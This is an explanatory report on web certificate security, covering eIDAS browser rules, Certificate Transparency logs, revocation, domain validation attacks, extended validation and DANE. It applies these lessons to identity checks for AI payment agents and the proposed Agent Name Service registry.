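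In November 2023, as negotiators were finishing the text behind closed doors, researchers published an open letter against it that eventually drew more than 500 signatures. They warned that any member state could approve a CA whose certificates would work across the EU, and that browsers could neither demand extra safeguards nor remove the CA without that government's permission. If the CA then signed a false certificate for a mail service, the state could use it to read the mail of people in other countries. With 27 governments able to add CAs, everyone's security would depend on the weakest one.

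The final regulation, published in April 2024, kept the duty to recognise qualified certificates and display the identity in them, as well as a ban on mandatory requirements beyond those in the regulation. A new Article 45a lets a browser maker take precautionary measures only if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or the integrity of identified certificates. The browser maker must notify the Commission and the national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and leaves the certificate's qualified status in place, it will ask the browser maker to end the measures.

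The negotiators also added a recital, an explanatory passage, that leaves browser makers free to secure web traffic as they think best. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) repeats the point and allows a qualified certificate to be bound to a separate, ordinary one. The ordinary certificate, issued by a CA in the browser's root store, secures the connection, and the qualified certificate only supplies the owner's name. A dishonest qualified provider could then put a false name on a site but couldn't read its traffic. This also largely meets the demand of Bitkom (2025), Germany's digital industry association, that qualified providers should not have to join browser root programmes.

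The researchers' worst fear therefore looks unlikely if regulators follow the recital. But a recital only guides the interpretation of a law and can't override its articles. The implementing regulation also permits standalone qualified certificates. A provider that browsers refused to trust for encryption could argue in court that Article 45 requires browsers to accept its certificates.

The standards apply from 6 January 2027. If a court accepted the provider's reading, browsers could still act against a hacked CA like DigiNotar, at least for the certificates they could identify. Acting against a CA like Entrust would be harder, because a long record of late reports and broken promises may not amount to a security breach.

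## How are bad certificates found and stopped?

Browser makers can only act against certificates they know about. DigiNotar's false Google certificate went unnoticed for seven weeks. In response, Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency (CT), a system of public logs in which anyone can look for certificates that a CA should not have signed. Once someone finds one, browsers have to stop accepting it, but for years they did this badly.

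### How a certificate log works

*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) describes a log as a growing list of certificates arranged in a Merkle tree. The tree consists of hashes, which are 32-byte codes calculated from other data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same hash.

In a log of eight certificates, the operator hashes each one to get H1 to H8, then hashes these in pairs. The operator keeps pairing and hashing the results until one hash remains. This hash is the tree's root, which is unrelated to the DNS root or a CA's root key.

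```
                   root
              /            \
         H1234              H5678
        /     \            /     \
     H12       H34      H56       H78
     / \       / \      / \       / \
   H1   H2   H3   H4  H5   H6   H7   H8
```

The operator signs the root together with the number of entries. Nobody can change, remove or reorder a certificate without changing the root.

Say that certificate 3 belongs to the supplier. The operator can prove that the log contains it by giving three hashes: H4, H12 and H5678. Anyone who has the certificate can then check the proof:

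1. Hash certificate 3 to get H3, and combine it with H4 to get H34.
2. Combine H12 with H34 to get H1234.
3. Combine H1234 with H5678, and compare the result with the signed root.

Doubling the number of certificates adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A tree of eight (2³) certificates therefore needs a proof of three hashes. A tree of a billion (just under 2³⁰) needs about thirty hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

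A second kind of proof, the consistency proof, shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose a monitor, someone who watches the log, saved the signed root when the log had six certificates, and the log now has eight. The operator supplies H1234, H56 and H78. The monitor combines the first two to recreate the old root, then uses all three to calculate the new one. If both results match the signed roots, the first six certificates haven't changed. For a log with a billion entries, the proof needs at most 31 hashes.

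Adding a certificate to the tree takes time, but customers want their certificates at once. The CA therefore sends the log a preliminary version, with a marker that makes browsers reject it. The log's operator replies with a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed period, typically 24 hours. The CA puts the timestamp in the final certificate, so a browser can check the operator's signature without contacting the log. Laurie and colleagues treat signing a false preliminary version as mis-issuance too, so a CA can't use the excuse that it signed nothing else.

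### How browsers made logging compulsory

Chrome began requiring logging for extended validation certificates in 2015 and for all new website certificates in 2018. Apple followed later in 2018, and Firefox in 2025. The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* now requires timestamps from two logs if a certificate lasts up to 180 days and from three if it lasts longer. The logs must come from at least two operators. Mozilla has similar requirements and accepts the logs on Chrome's list, so Google effectively decides which logs count in Firefox too.

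The logs have exposed faults at many CAs, including Symantec's unauthorised test certificates. Chromium's *Certificate Transparency* notes that some CAs had not known about their own faults. The drawback is that the logs publish every domain name that gets a certificate, and Chrome doesn't let owners hide any. A company that gives an unreleased product its own domain may reveal the product's name before launch.

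Until 2026 a CA could still issue unlogged certificates to customers who didn't need browsers to accept them. DigiCert (2026) ended that option on 1 June because Google's root programme now requires CAs to log all their website certificates, even those for tests. Honest CAs will now log the certificates the payment agent encounters, though an intruder at a hacked CA could keep a false one out of the logs. Chrome would reject that certificate for lacking timestamps, but most software outside browsers doesn't check for them, so the payment agent would probably accept it.

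### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina signed twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS resolver, without Cloudflare's permission. An attacker could have posed as the resolver and sent users to false sites if they had the secret key for one of these certificates and intercepted the connection of a user whose software trusted Fina. Microsoft's root store included Fina, but Google's, Apple's and Mozilla's did not.

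Cloudflare did not notice the certificates in the public logs for eighteen months, even though it runs a log itself and sells a service that watches for false certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives three reasons. Its alerts didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses. It owned so many domains that staff couldn't review all the alerts by hand, and it had no adequate filter. Because of the noise, it hadn't switched on alerts for all its domains.

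Somebody posted about the certificates on Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare's staff misjudged two reports sent through the company's official channel and began to investigate only on 3 September, after a message appeared on a public mailing list. That day Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, told Mozilla's policy forum that three of the certificates were still valid. Microsoft blocked the certificates about ten hours after Cloudflare's team picked up the message, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning. Fina had revoked five of the twelve within an hour of signing them but left the others valid for between nine days and more than three months.

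Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Perincic, writing for Fina in *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, said that staff had entered the address by mistake in internal tests, and that the secret keys never left Fina and no longer exist. Cloudflare could not verify this. Perincic also reported a thirteenth certificate, for 2.2.2.2, which belongs to Oracle. Fina's published procedures had permitted such tests since 2019, and a commenter asked how that fitted with its promise to follow the industry's rules. Others used the logs to find more invalid certificates that Fina's report had left out.

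Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky, because Fina could have left these certificates out of the logs, and most DNS software accepts unlogged certificates. The log worked as designed, but it couldn't prevent the mistake or automatically alert Cloudflare. Three weeks later Cloudflare announced a public dashboard for searching the logs. Such tools help, but a small supplier is even less likely than Cloudflare to watch for certificates it never ordered.

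### One log, two histories

A dishonest log operator could keep two versions of the tree, one containing a false certificate to satisfy the victim's software and one omitting it to show to monitors. Each version would pass its own checks. But if anyone obtained signed roots from both, the operator could not produce a consistency proof between them, and its signatures would prove the fraud.

Laurie and colleagues expected browsers, monitors and others to exchange signed roots, a practice they called gossip, but left the method for a later document. No general gossip system came into use. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025), by a Google engineer, describes a monitor that checks the logs for consistency, missing certificates and broken promises, often in close to real time. These checks expose many faults, but a log operator who recognised Google's monitor could show it an honest version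 of the log while showing others a different one.

Google therefore also audits some of the timestamps that Chrome users receive. This also helps because a timestamp is only a promise to log the certificate. Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency SCT Auditing* points out that a CA and two log operators could conspire to produce a certificate that Chrome accepts and no log contains. A CA that ran one of the logs would need only one accomplice. Until 2022, Chrome guarded against this by requiring a timestamp from one of Google's own logs. Hardenize welcomed the end of that rule in *Chrome Removes One Google Log Requirement From CT Policy* because Google's logs had been a single point of failure.

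### Logs in 2026

The first logs calculated each proof on request, which takes a lot of computing when many people query a database with billions of entries. The newer design divides the tree into fixed files called tiles, which ordinary web caches can store and serve. Monitors then calculate the proofs themselves. The new timestamps also contain the entry's position in the log, so the operator has to assign that position before promising to publish the entry. One implementation, Sunlight, publishes the entry before issuing the timestamp, so it can't miss the deadline (McPherrin, 2025, *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*).

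Chrome began accepting tiled logs in March 2025 but still required a timestamp from an older log, in case the new software failed. By November, three operators were running approved tiled logs, and DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping the requirement. Chrome's policy no longer includes it. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) was meant to replace the 2013 protocol, but Chrome still tests logs against either the 2013 version or the tiled design.

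**Merkle Tree Certificates** would build the log into the certificate to reduce the signature data sent when a secure connection is set up. Engineers want signatures that a future quantum computer couldn't forge, but a standard one takes about 2,400 bytes, compared with 64 for a common signature today, and each connection needs several. Under the new design, a CA adds certificates to a Merkle tree and signs the root once for a whole batch. The website then sends a short proof that its certificate is in the tree. A browser that already has the signed root doesn't need a separate signature from the CA or timestamps from several logs.

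A certificate would not work unless it was logged, because the proof of logging would replace the signature. A CA could still show different trees to different people, so the design has independent parties sign the tree roots as well. A browser that hasn't recently updated its tree roots would need a larger certificate. The format is still experimental in 2026. An IETF working group is standardizing it, and Google and Cloudflare are testing it, aiming for public use from 2027.

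### Why revocation often failed

When the supplier reports a stolen key, its CA can revoke the certificate by adding the certificate's serial number to a signed list that browsers download. These lists can become too large for a phone to download before opening a page. In 2014 a software flaw called Heartbleed exposed the secret keys of many websites, and the mass revocations increased one CA's list from about 22 KB to nearly 5 MB.

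The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets the browser query the CA about one certificate instead. Sometimes no answer arrives, because the CA's server is down or because the browser is on hotel Wi-Fi, which often blocks other traffic until a guest logs in. Most browsers connected anyway, since refusing would have made safe sites unreachable. But a thief usually has to intercept a victim's connection to use a stolen certificate, and can then block the OCSP query too, so these browsers would accept the certificate even after the CA had revoked it.

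OCSP also harmed privacy. Every query revealed to the CA which site someone at a given internet address was visiting, and most queries were unencrypted, so the network's operator could read them. To avoid this, the website can fetch a recent OCSP answer itself and send it with the certificate, which is called stapling. But a thief who has stolen the site's key can leave the answer out. A certificate can carry an instruction to reject it if no answer comes with it, but Chrome never supported that instruction.

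Browser makers eventually began sending revocation data to browsers in advance, so that browsers didn't have to request it when connecting to a site. Since 2012 Google has sent Chrome a list of important revocations, called a CRLSet. A thief can't block a list that the browser already has, and checking it reveals nothing to the CA. Google leaves most revocations out to keep the list small. In 2015 academic researchers found that it contained only 0.35% of all revocations.

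Mozilla's CRLite covers nearly all revocations by compressing them, and the compression depends on the public logs. The original design puts all revoked certificates into a filter, a compact table that never misses a revoked certificate but sometimes flags a valid one. Because the logs list almost every certificate in use, Mozilla can test them all in advance. It puts the false alarms in a second filter, that filter's errors in a third, and so on until no errors remain. In 2025, Firefox began rejecting certificates using a more compact version of this design, which needs about 300 KB of downloads a day. Someone who blocked the updates for long enough could still keep a new revocation from reaching Firefox.

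### Letting certificates expire

Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service in August 2025. It gave privacy as the main reason, though the service was also answering about 340 billion queries a month. It still publishes revocation lists, and in January 2026 it gave everyone access to certificates that last 160 hours, just under seven days. These expire too soon to need revocation.

The rest of the industry is moving in the same direction more slowly. *Upcoming changes for 3p applications relying on Chrome's CT Log Lists* (DeBlasio, 2026) confirms that the CA/Browser Forum's limit on certificate lifetimes fell to 200 days in March 2026. The table gives the full schedule. Its last column assumes that a thief steals the key at a random point in the certificate's life and that nobody revokes the certificate.

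| Certificate issued | Maximum lifetime | Average time the thief can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | About 24 days |
| Let's Encrypt's short option | 160 hours | About 3 days |

The Forum is also reducing how long a CA can rely on an earlier check of who controls a domain, from 398 days to 10 in 2029. Under the old limits, an owner who lost a domain just after a check could still obtain a certificate for it up to 398 days later and use that certificate for another 398 days, more than two years in total. From 2029 the total will be at most 57 days.

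Expiry works without anyone having to make a decision. Entrust hesitated to revoke certificates that broke the rules, but a CA can't postpone an expiry date. Expiry also protects software that never checks for revocation, which probably includes many agents. With a six-day limit, DigiNotar's false Google certificate would have expired before the large-scale interception began, though an attacker who knew about the limit would presumably have acted sooner.

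Short lifetimes make websites depend more on their CA. If a CA is unavailable for a week, every site that uses its six-day certificates will be left with an expired one unless it can switch to another CA. Site owners need software that renews certificates automatically, and some older equipment can't run it. Cutting lifetimes from 398 days to 47 also fills the logs faster, because the same number of sites needs more than eight times as many certificates. That adds only about three hashes to a proof, but monitors have to read every new entry.

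Even a six-day certificate lifetime is long for an agent that can send $50,000 in a few seconds. Expiry limits how long a theft can continue, but it does little to protect the first payment.

### What ANS's log would show about an agent

Courtney and colleagues' Agent Name Service (ANS) proposal applies the same kind of log to agents. Each entry lists the agent's domain and version, fingerprints of its two certificates, the method used to check control of the domain, and the registration authority that handled the application. Later entries record renewals, revocations and new versions.

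| Question about the invoicing agent | Can the log answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did somebody register an agent under the supplier's domain without permission? | Yes, if the supplier looks |
| When did this domain first register an agent? | Yes, for registrations in that log |
| Has its description changed? | Only if the owner submitted the description, and the log stores a hash, not the text |
| Is the declared version the one that is running? | No |
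| What instructions has it received, and what has it done? | No |
| Which agents operate without registering? | No |

The log could help the payment agent even when a thief uses a look-alike domain. The thief's registration would be genuine, but the log might show that it was two days old, while the supplier's agent had a record going back years. The payment agent could hold a large payment to any agent with such a short history. But the public log would also show competitors how often the supplier updates its software.

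ANS improves on certificate logs in one respect. An agent can send a receipt that contains the proof of inclusion itself, so the payment agent doesn't have to rely on a promise to add the entry later. The payment agent can also check the receipt without contacting the log, which would reveal whom it is about to pay. But the receipt proves only that the agent registered. The receipt remains mathematically valid even if the supplier revokes the registration an hour later, so the payment agent still has to check the agent's current status.

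Courtney and colleagues use revocation lists and OCSP, and aim to publish changes within five minutes. They don't limit the life of an agent's private certificate as strictly as the Forum limits public ones, and the registration in their example lasts seven months. Under the draft, a payment agent that needs the log but can't reach it falls back on the weaker Silver checks and records the downgrade. This repeats the browsers' mistake with OCSP, because a thief who can block access to the log can remove the extra protection of Gold.

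According to GoDaddy's *Building Trust at Internet Scale* (2025), any third party can confirm that nobody has secretly altered the log, but this is true only if people compare the versions they see. Chrome requires timestamps from two log operators, whereas ANS accepts a single log, and the same company may run both that log and the registration authority. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that such a company, if compromised, could forge entries with no independent check. Their main remedy is to publish the log's root on a public ledger that the company doesn't control. Comparing the log with the ledger would reveal conflicting histories, but their procedure for verifying an agent doesn't include this step.

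Outside monitors could also compare an agent's live DNS records and description with the log. The draft allows up to 24 hours to detect a changed DNS record, and the registration authority must wait for reports from several monitors before it acts. Requiring several reports protects honest agents from false accusations, but the process is far too slow to stop a payment. The payment agent would do better to refuse a large payment when it can't confirm the supplier's current status, although anyone able to block access to the log could then delay the supplier's payments.

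## What can a certificate prove about who is behind a name?

Logs and revocation help against certificates that a CA should not have signed, but a thief can get a valid certificate for a look-alike domain, because domain validation (DV) checks only whether the applicant controls the domain. Extended validation (EV) also checks the legal identity of the organisation behind the name, and browsers displayed that identity beside the address for about twelve years.

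### How a CA checks who controls a domain

Site owners used to apply for DV certificates by hand, pasting a request into a CA's web page and following its instructions. Barnes, Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME)*, report from informal tests that webmasters often needed one to three hours. Their protocol, ACME, lets software do the work. The software first creates a pair of keys, opens an account with the CA, and signs its later messages with the secret key. It then gets a certificate for example.org in four steps:

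1. The software sends the CA an order listing the domain names it wants in the certificate.
2. The CA replies with one or more challenges, each containing a random token too long to guess.
3. The software joins the token to a fingerprint of its account key. It puts the result in a file at a fixed address on the website, or puts a hash of it in a DNS record at _acme-challenge.example.org. The CA fetches the file or the record and compares it with the value it expects.
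4. The software sends the website's public key in a signed request. The CA signs the certificate, and the software downloads it.

The fingerprint ties the proof to one applicant, so a thief can't pass off the supplier's file as an answer from his own account. But the CA doesn't need to know who the applicant is, and even contact details are optional.

The CA fetches the file over an unencrypted connection because, on some shared servers, another customer could answer an encrypted request. Anyone who can redirect the CA's request can therefore pass the test.

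### Diverting the check

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which internet addresses they can reach, and BGP has no built-in way to verify these announcements. An attacker who controls a network can announce the supplier's addresses, and some other networks will start sending him the supplier's traffic. He then applies for a certificate for example.org. The CA's request for the proof file goes to his server, which returns the file. The diversion only needs to last a few minutes, but he can use the certificate until it expires or the CA revokes it.

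Princeton researchers obtained certificates for their own domain this way from five CAs in 2018. In February 2022, thieves used the method against KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange. They diverted traffic for a server that supplied code to the exchange's website, got a valid certificate for the server's name, and delivered altered code that sent them about $1.9 million of customers' money.

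The usual defence is to run the check from several places, since a false route often reaches only part of the internet. Let's Encrypt began doing this in 2020. Since September 2025, the CA/Browser Forum's rules have required every CA to repeat the check from at least two remote locations and to refuse the certificate if more than one disagrees. The minimum rises in stages to five in December 2026. Unmitigated Risk suggests that CAs could reduce the cost by sharing "domain control notaries". A notary that many CAs relied on would also be a more valuable target to attackers.

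These checks don't stop every diversion. Networks use the most specific route available, so if the attacker announces a narrower block of addresses than the supplier does, his route can spread almost everywhere and the checks from every location can reach him instead of the supplier. Extra locations also don't help if he has the password to the supplier's DNS account, because every location will receive the record he created.

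### Free certificates and encrypted traffic

Let's Encrypt belongs to the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), an American non-profit created in 2013. Its early team included Josh Aas, who still runs it, Peter Eckersley of the EFF, and Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan. ISRG (2025) names five initial sponsors: Mozilla, the EFF, the network companies Cisco and Akamai, and IdenTrust, an established CA. IdenTrust also signed for Let's Encrypt with one of its own roots, so browsers that already trusted IdenTrust accepted certificates from Let's Encrypt. Companies and tens of thousands of individuals have since donated, and ISRG reports a recent €1 million from the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body.

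Let's Encrypt issued its first certificate in September 2015 and its millionth the following March. By September 2025 it was issuing more than ten million on some days. According to ISRG's annual report, the number of websites it serves rose from 492 million to 762 million during 2025. The later figure is almost twice the number of registered domain names, so it must include many subdomains. W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Let's Encrypt for websites* (2026) found Let's Encrypt certificates on 60.7% of websites in January 2026.

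The share of web pages that people load over encrypted connections has risen to about 80% worldwide and 95% in the United States. ISRG gives the starting point as below 30% in one account and 39% in another, but either way the increase is large. ISRG acknowledges that Let's Encrypt was not the only cause, since browser makers were also starting to mark unencrypted sites as insecure. Free certificates removed the main excuse site owners had for ignoring those warnings.

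Automation also lets a single mistake affect many certificates. In January 2022 Let's Encrypt had to revoke about two million certificates because of an error in its validation process. ISRG's engineers responded with an addition to ACME that lets a CA tell customers' software to renew early, before a mass revocation breaks their sites. An agent index that relied on automatic checks would need a similar way to prompt early renewal.

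### Certificates for phishing sites

Phishing sites can get free certificates as easily as honest ones. The browser's padlock meant only that the connection was encrypted and that the site controlled the domain in the address bar, but many people took it as a sign that the site was safe. In June 2019 the FBI warned the public not to trust a site just because it had a padlock. Critics of Let's Encrypt thought it should refuse certificates to fraudsters.

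The security researcher Scott Helme argues in *The power to revoke lies with the CA* that a CA should not police content. Once nearly every site needs a certificate, a CA that judges its customers becomes a censor, and trademark owners and people with grudges will ask it to act for them. His example is paypal-class-action.com, which contains a famous brand but might belong to the brand's legitimate critics.

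A CA is also badly placed to make this judgement. It checks a domain name, often before the site has any content, and the owner can change the content the next day. A registrar or hosting company can do more to stop a phishing site. But Helme goes too far in saying a CA should revoke a certificate only if its holder asks or somebody else proves they have the secret key. Under that rule, Fina could have left its certificates for Cloudflare's address valid, since Fina was the holder and Cloudflare didn't have the keys.

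### What extended validation added

Certificate authorities (CAs) created extended validation (EV) certificates at the request of a browser maker and the financial industry, who wanted to help people tell banks from phishing sites. EV certificates became widely available in 2007 (Rowley and Hollebeek, 2018, *EV Certificates & DigiCert*). Besides control of the domain, the CA checks that the company is in good standing in an official register and has a verifiable address and telephone number. This takes days or weeks, and the CA charges extra for it.

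Chrome and Firefox used to show the result to the left of the web address, as in "PayPal, Inc. [US]". For a time, Safari replaced the address with the company's name. The name wasn't always helpful. Visitors to the personal finance site mint.com saw "Intuit Inc.", its owner.

Under the Forum's guidelines, an EV certificate also gives a visitor no assurance that the company is actively doing business, obeys the law, deals honestly or is safe to do business with.

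### The second Stripe

In 2017 Ian Carroll, a security researcher, registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky. The payments company Stripe is incorporated in Delaware. *Final part of phishing with EV* explains that American states keep separate company registers, so registering a name in Delaware doesn't stop someone else from using it in Kentucky. Comodo then sold Carroll an EV certificate for his site. Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018) quotes him as saying that the whole process took less than an hour of his time and cost about $177. Safari showed the name "Stripe, Inc" instead of the site's address, so an attacker wouldn't even have needed a convincing domain, as Willison's *Extended Validation is Broken* points out.

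Carroll used the site to publish an essay about the problem. Comodo revoked the certificate in March 2018. Comodo CA (2018) later apologised, explaining that an employee had mistaken the demonstration for an attempt to deceive. Helme paid for a replacement from GoDaddy, which revoked it within about a day of Carroll announcing that the site was back. GoDaddy's stated reason was "cessation of operation", although the site was still operating.

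GoDaddy's certificate started an argument on Mozilla's policy forum that continued after GoDaddy revoked the certificate. In *Sigh. stripe.ian.sh back with EV certificate for Stripe, Inc of Kentucky*, Hardeman (2018) was "aghast" that another CA had issued it. He thought a name should go to the company that most people associate with it, and suggested publishing applications so that others could object. Ryan Sleevi, who worked on Chrome, replied that by this test Apple Computer would once have lost its name to Apple Corps, the Beatles' company. Sleevi noted that domain names have a policy for such disputes, while CAs were deciding them with no neutral procedure.

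Wayne Thayer of Mozilla defended the revocations because the rules require a CA to revoke a certificate containing "inaccurate or misleading" information. Eric Mill answered that the information was correct. Mill had the better argument about the certificate, because it accurately identified Carroll's company, including its state. The browsers misled people by displaying only the name and country, which were the same for both companies.

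### Whether anyone noticed

The display could protect people only if they noticed when it was missing. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) tested this on Chrome users. For two weeks that January, the researchers, all from Google, hid the EV display from a randomly chosen 1% of users and compared them with another 1% who could still see it. Each group contained millions of people. Hiding the display simulated a perfect copy of a familiar site that lacked only the EV certificate.

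| Behaviour on sites with EV certificates | EV display shown | EV display hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted, relative to page visits | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Saved card details used when Chrome offered them | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Page visits ended by closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Page visits on which users opened the site information box | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. People who saw the company's name clicked on it more often, perhaps by accident, since it was a large target. For forms, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.30 percentage points to a rise of 0.37, which rules out all but a small effect. The researchers also tested the 20 most visited EV sites separately and, after correcting for the number of tests, found that people visited one of them less often without the display.

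Thompson and colleagues then surveyed 592 Americans and 650 Britons about a login page for PayPal or HSBC. Some saw the right country code beside the company's name, some saw none, and others saw the code for Mexico (MX), Russia or Brazil. The code made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in. At most 8% of any group said it looked strange. One respondent wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit."

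The experiment couldn't show what people would do on a site with an obviously wrong address, where a missing company name might prompt a closer look. It also measured averages, so a few careful users could have benefited without affecting the figures. But EV's designers meant it to protect people from phishing, and a warning that only a few careful people notice does that poorly.

DV proves control of a domain name, but the same research suggests that many people don't read the name, which is a problem for anyone relying on it alone. In another survey, more than 1,000 Americans saw a Google login page at an address that really belonged to tinyurl.com. None of the changes the researchers made to emphasise the true domain significantly improved participants' judgement.

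### The removal and the CAs' defence

Apple removed company names from Safari's address bar in 2018. Chrome did the same in September 2019 and Firefox in October, though both still showed the name to anyone who clicked for details. In the slides for their study, Thompson and colleagues compare two designs for a car's dashboard light, one that comes on when the engine is fine and one that warns of a fault. Google preferred the warning approach and planned eventually to remove the padlock too. The EU, by contrast, has since required browsers to display the names in its own identity certificates.

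CAs lost the most visible part of an expensive product, the green address bar that browsers showed for extended validation certificates. In *Extended Validation Certificates are Dead*, Hunt mocks a Comodo marketing email that told customers they could "activate the green address bar" by buying one.

Rowley and Hollebeek, writing for DigiCert before the removals, offered a more serious defence of EV as brand protection. DigiCert compared each new application with the EV certificates it had already issued. If another customer had the same company name, the applicant needed that customer's permission or had to go through a dispute process. DigiCert had refused an application for "Stripe, Inc" on these grounds, although the Forum's rules would have allowed the certificate.

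They conceded that the first applicant could block a name and that a rejected applicant could go to another CA, as Carroll's two certificates showed. They suggested checking trademarks, meeting applicants in person and adding a standard company identifier to certificates. A trademark check would have stopped Carroll, but it wouldn't settle every conflict, because two companies can own the same mark for different goods.

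Hardeman also argued for EV on the grounds that nobody had shown a case of a person being phished after relying on it. This is weak evidence that EV worked. If most people didn't notice a missing company name, phishers had little reason to spend $177 and leave a trail in a company register.

### When software reads the certificate

A payment agent can check every field on every connection and doesn't mistake a familiar logo for proof, so the main finding against EV in browsers doesn't apply to it. If its owner allows payments only to a certain company, ordinary code can refuse any certificate that lacks that company's details. This check should stay in ordinary code, because a language model judging whether "Stripe, Inc" looks right could make the same mistake as a person.

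Software can't make an ambiguous name unique. Kentucky's register now also includes the payments company, which has registered to do business there. Kentucky Secretary of State's *Annual Report* (2024) lists "STRIPE, INC." with Delaware as its state of origin and 1034783 as its company number. EV certificates contain a company's place of incorporation and its registration number there, which can distinguish companies that share a name. The payment agent should compare both with the details in the supplier's contract. A new customer who knows only the supplier's trading name still has to find out which company that name refers to.

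A second difficulty is that most honest sites never bought EV. In Google's experiment, only about 6% of page visits were to sites that had it, so its absence was normal. If few agents had proof of legal identity, a payment agent that demanded it would have to turn away most honest agents, and suppliers would gain little by obtaining it until customers demanded it. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes the same collective-action problem in the history of internet security, where a safer protocol often brought little benefit until others adopted it too. The paper recommends building security into agent protocols before insecure versions become established. For identity, that could mean requiring proof from the start for a narrow group, such as agents that accept large payments. Requiring it from every hobbyist's agent would be costly and would expose people who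 have good reasons to stay anonymous.

### A verified badge for agents

GoDaddy gives an "ANS-verified" badge to every agent in its Agent Name Service registry. The company says the badge will help people tell "vetted agents from potentially malicious ones". Registration lets anyone confirm which domain the agent belongs to. GoDaddy confirms the identity of the organisation behind an agent only if the agent has "extended verification".

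The thief can therefore get the badge for his look-alike domain, and a customer who sees the word "verified" may conclude that the thief is the supplier. The padlock caused the same kind of confusion when people took a secure connection to mean an honest site. GoDaddy should also know the limits of the stronger check, because it sold Carroll a certificate for "Stripe, Inc" and then revoked it.

The badge also depends on people looking at it, and Thompson and colleagues' results suggest that many won't notice if it is missing. A dishonest website operator can copy the image. Hardeman predicted in 2018 that if browsers dropped the EV display, CAs and less scrupulous security companies would sell endorsement badges for web pages. With ANS, software can check the certificates and the log behind the badge. But software needs separate signed fields for the domain, the company's registration number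 and place of registration, who checked them and when, rather than the word "verified". The payment agent's owner can then decide which of these to require for a $50,000 payment.

None of those fields would show whether the agent behaves well. The NANDA proposal tries to cover conduct by adding other claims to an agent's record. Wang and colleagues suggest certifications from outside bodies, such as a "kid-safe" label, and scores from auditing services for reliability, security and fairness. A search could then leave out agents without the right label. A signature on such a claim proves who made it, but not that the test was sound or that the agent hasn't changed since. Some labels could come from the agent's owner, because the design allows self-declared descriptions of content as well as independently verified ones.

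Legal identity is still useful when something goes wrong, because the victim knows whom to sue and the police know where to start. It works best against an established supplier with assets and a reputation to lose. But a thief could register a company for about $100, pass the identity checks, take the $50,000 and abandon the company.

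## Could DNSSEC replace certificate authorities?

When a CA checks who controls a domain, it vouches for something it learned through DNS. DANE (DNS-Based Authentication of Named Entities) would leave the CA out. The supplier publishes a fingerprint of its key in the DNS records for example.org and signs those records with DNSSEC. The payment agent then compares the fingerprint with the key the supplier's server presents. Hoffman and Schlyter (2012) set out the standard in *The DNS-Based Authentication of Named Entities (DANE) Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol*, a year after the DigiNotar break-in, and argue that whoever manages a name should also vouch for its key.

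### One record and six keys

DANE puts the fingerprint in a record type called TLSA, which doesn't stand for anything. The supplier's record could look like this:

```
_443._tcp.example.org.  IN TLSA  3 1 1  8f2c...41d7
```

| Part | Meaning here | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| _443._tcp | The record covers secure web connections, on port 443 | _25._tcp covers mail between servers |
| 3 (usage) | The server's key must match, and no CA is needed | 0 names the CA that must have signed. 1 names the certificate, which still needs a trusted CA. 2 names the domain's own private CA |
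| 1 (selector) | The fingerprint covers only the public key | 0 covers the whole certificate |
| 1 (matching type) | The data is a SHA-256 hash | 0 gives the full data, 2 a longer hash |
| 8f2c...41d7 | The hash itself | |

Usages 0 and 1 add a check to the ordinary one, while 2 and 3 replace the public CA.

A zone usually has one key that signs its records and another that signs only the zone's keys, so that its owner can store the second one offline. To check the supplier's record, the payment agent follows six keys up to the root:

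1. The record key for example.org signed the TLSA record.
2. The second key for example.org signed the record key.
3. The .org zone contains a hash of that second key, signed with .org's record key.
4. The second key for .org signed .org's record key.
5. The root zone contains a hash of .org's second key, signed with the root's record key, which Verisign holds.
6. The root's key-signing key, which ICANN holds, signed Verisign's key. The payment agent's software already has a copy of its public half.

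To forge the TLSA record, a thief needs one of these keys or control over someone who uses them. The operator of .com can't sign anything for example.org, whereas any CA in the root store could issue an ordinary certificate for it. *DNSSEC, the DANE PKI (and OpenSSL)* (Dukhovni, 2025) lists, by country, how many CA certificates Fedora Linux trusts. The counts add up to 142 certificates from 26 countries and territories, including 59 from the United States and 10 from China.

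DANE also simplifies revocation. If someone steals the supplier's key, the supplier publishes the fingerprint of a new one. The old fingerprint stops working once its signature and any stored copies expire.

DANE doesn't stop an attacker who uses a look-alike domain. Hoffman and Schlyter concede that it would even let the attacker bypass the few CAs that refuse to issue certificates for names resembling popular ones.

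### Why browsers declined

Chrome once supported something close to DANE. ImperialViolet's *DANE stapled certificates* (2012), by the Google engineer Adam Langley, repeats Dan Kaminsky's argument that DNSSEC could let people get things done with fewer meetings. If two companies want their private servers to connect securely, one usually has to persuade the other to install its CA certificate. With DANE, they could look up each other's keys instead.

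Google later removed the feature. Langley explains why in ImperialViolet's *Why not DANE in browsers* (2015), which separates two uses of the record.

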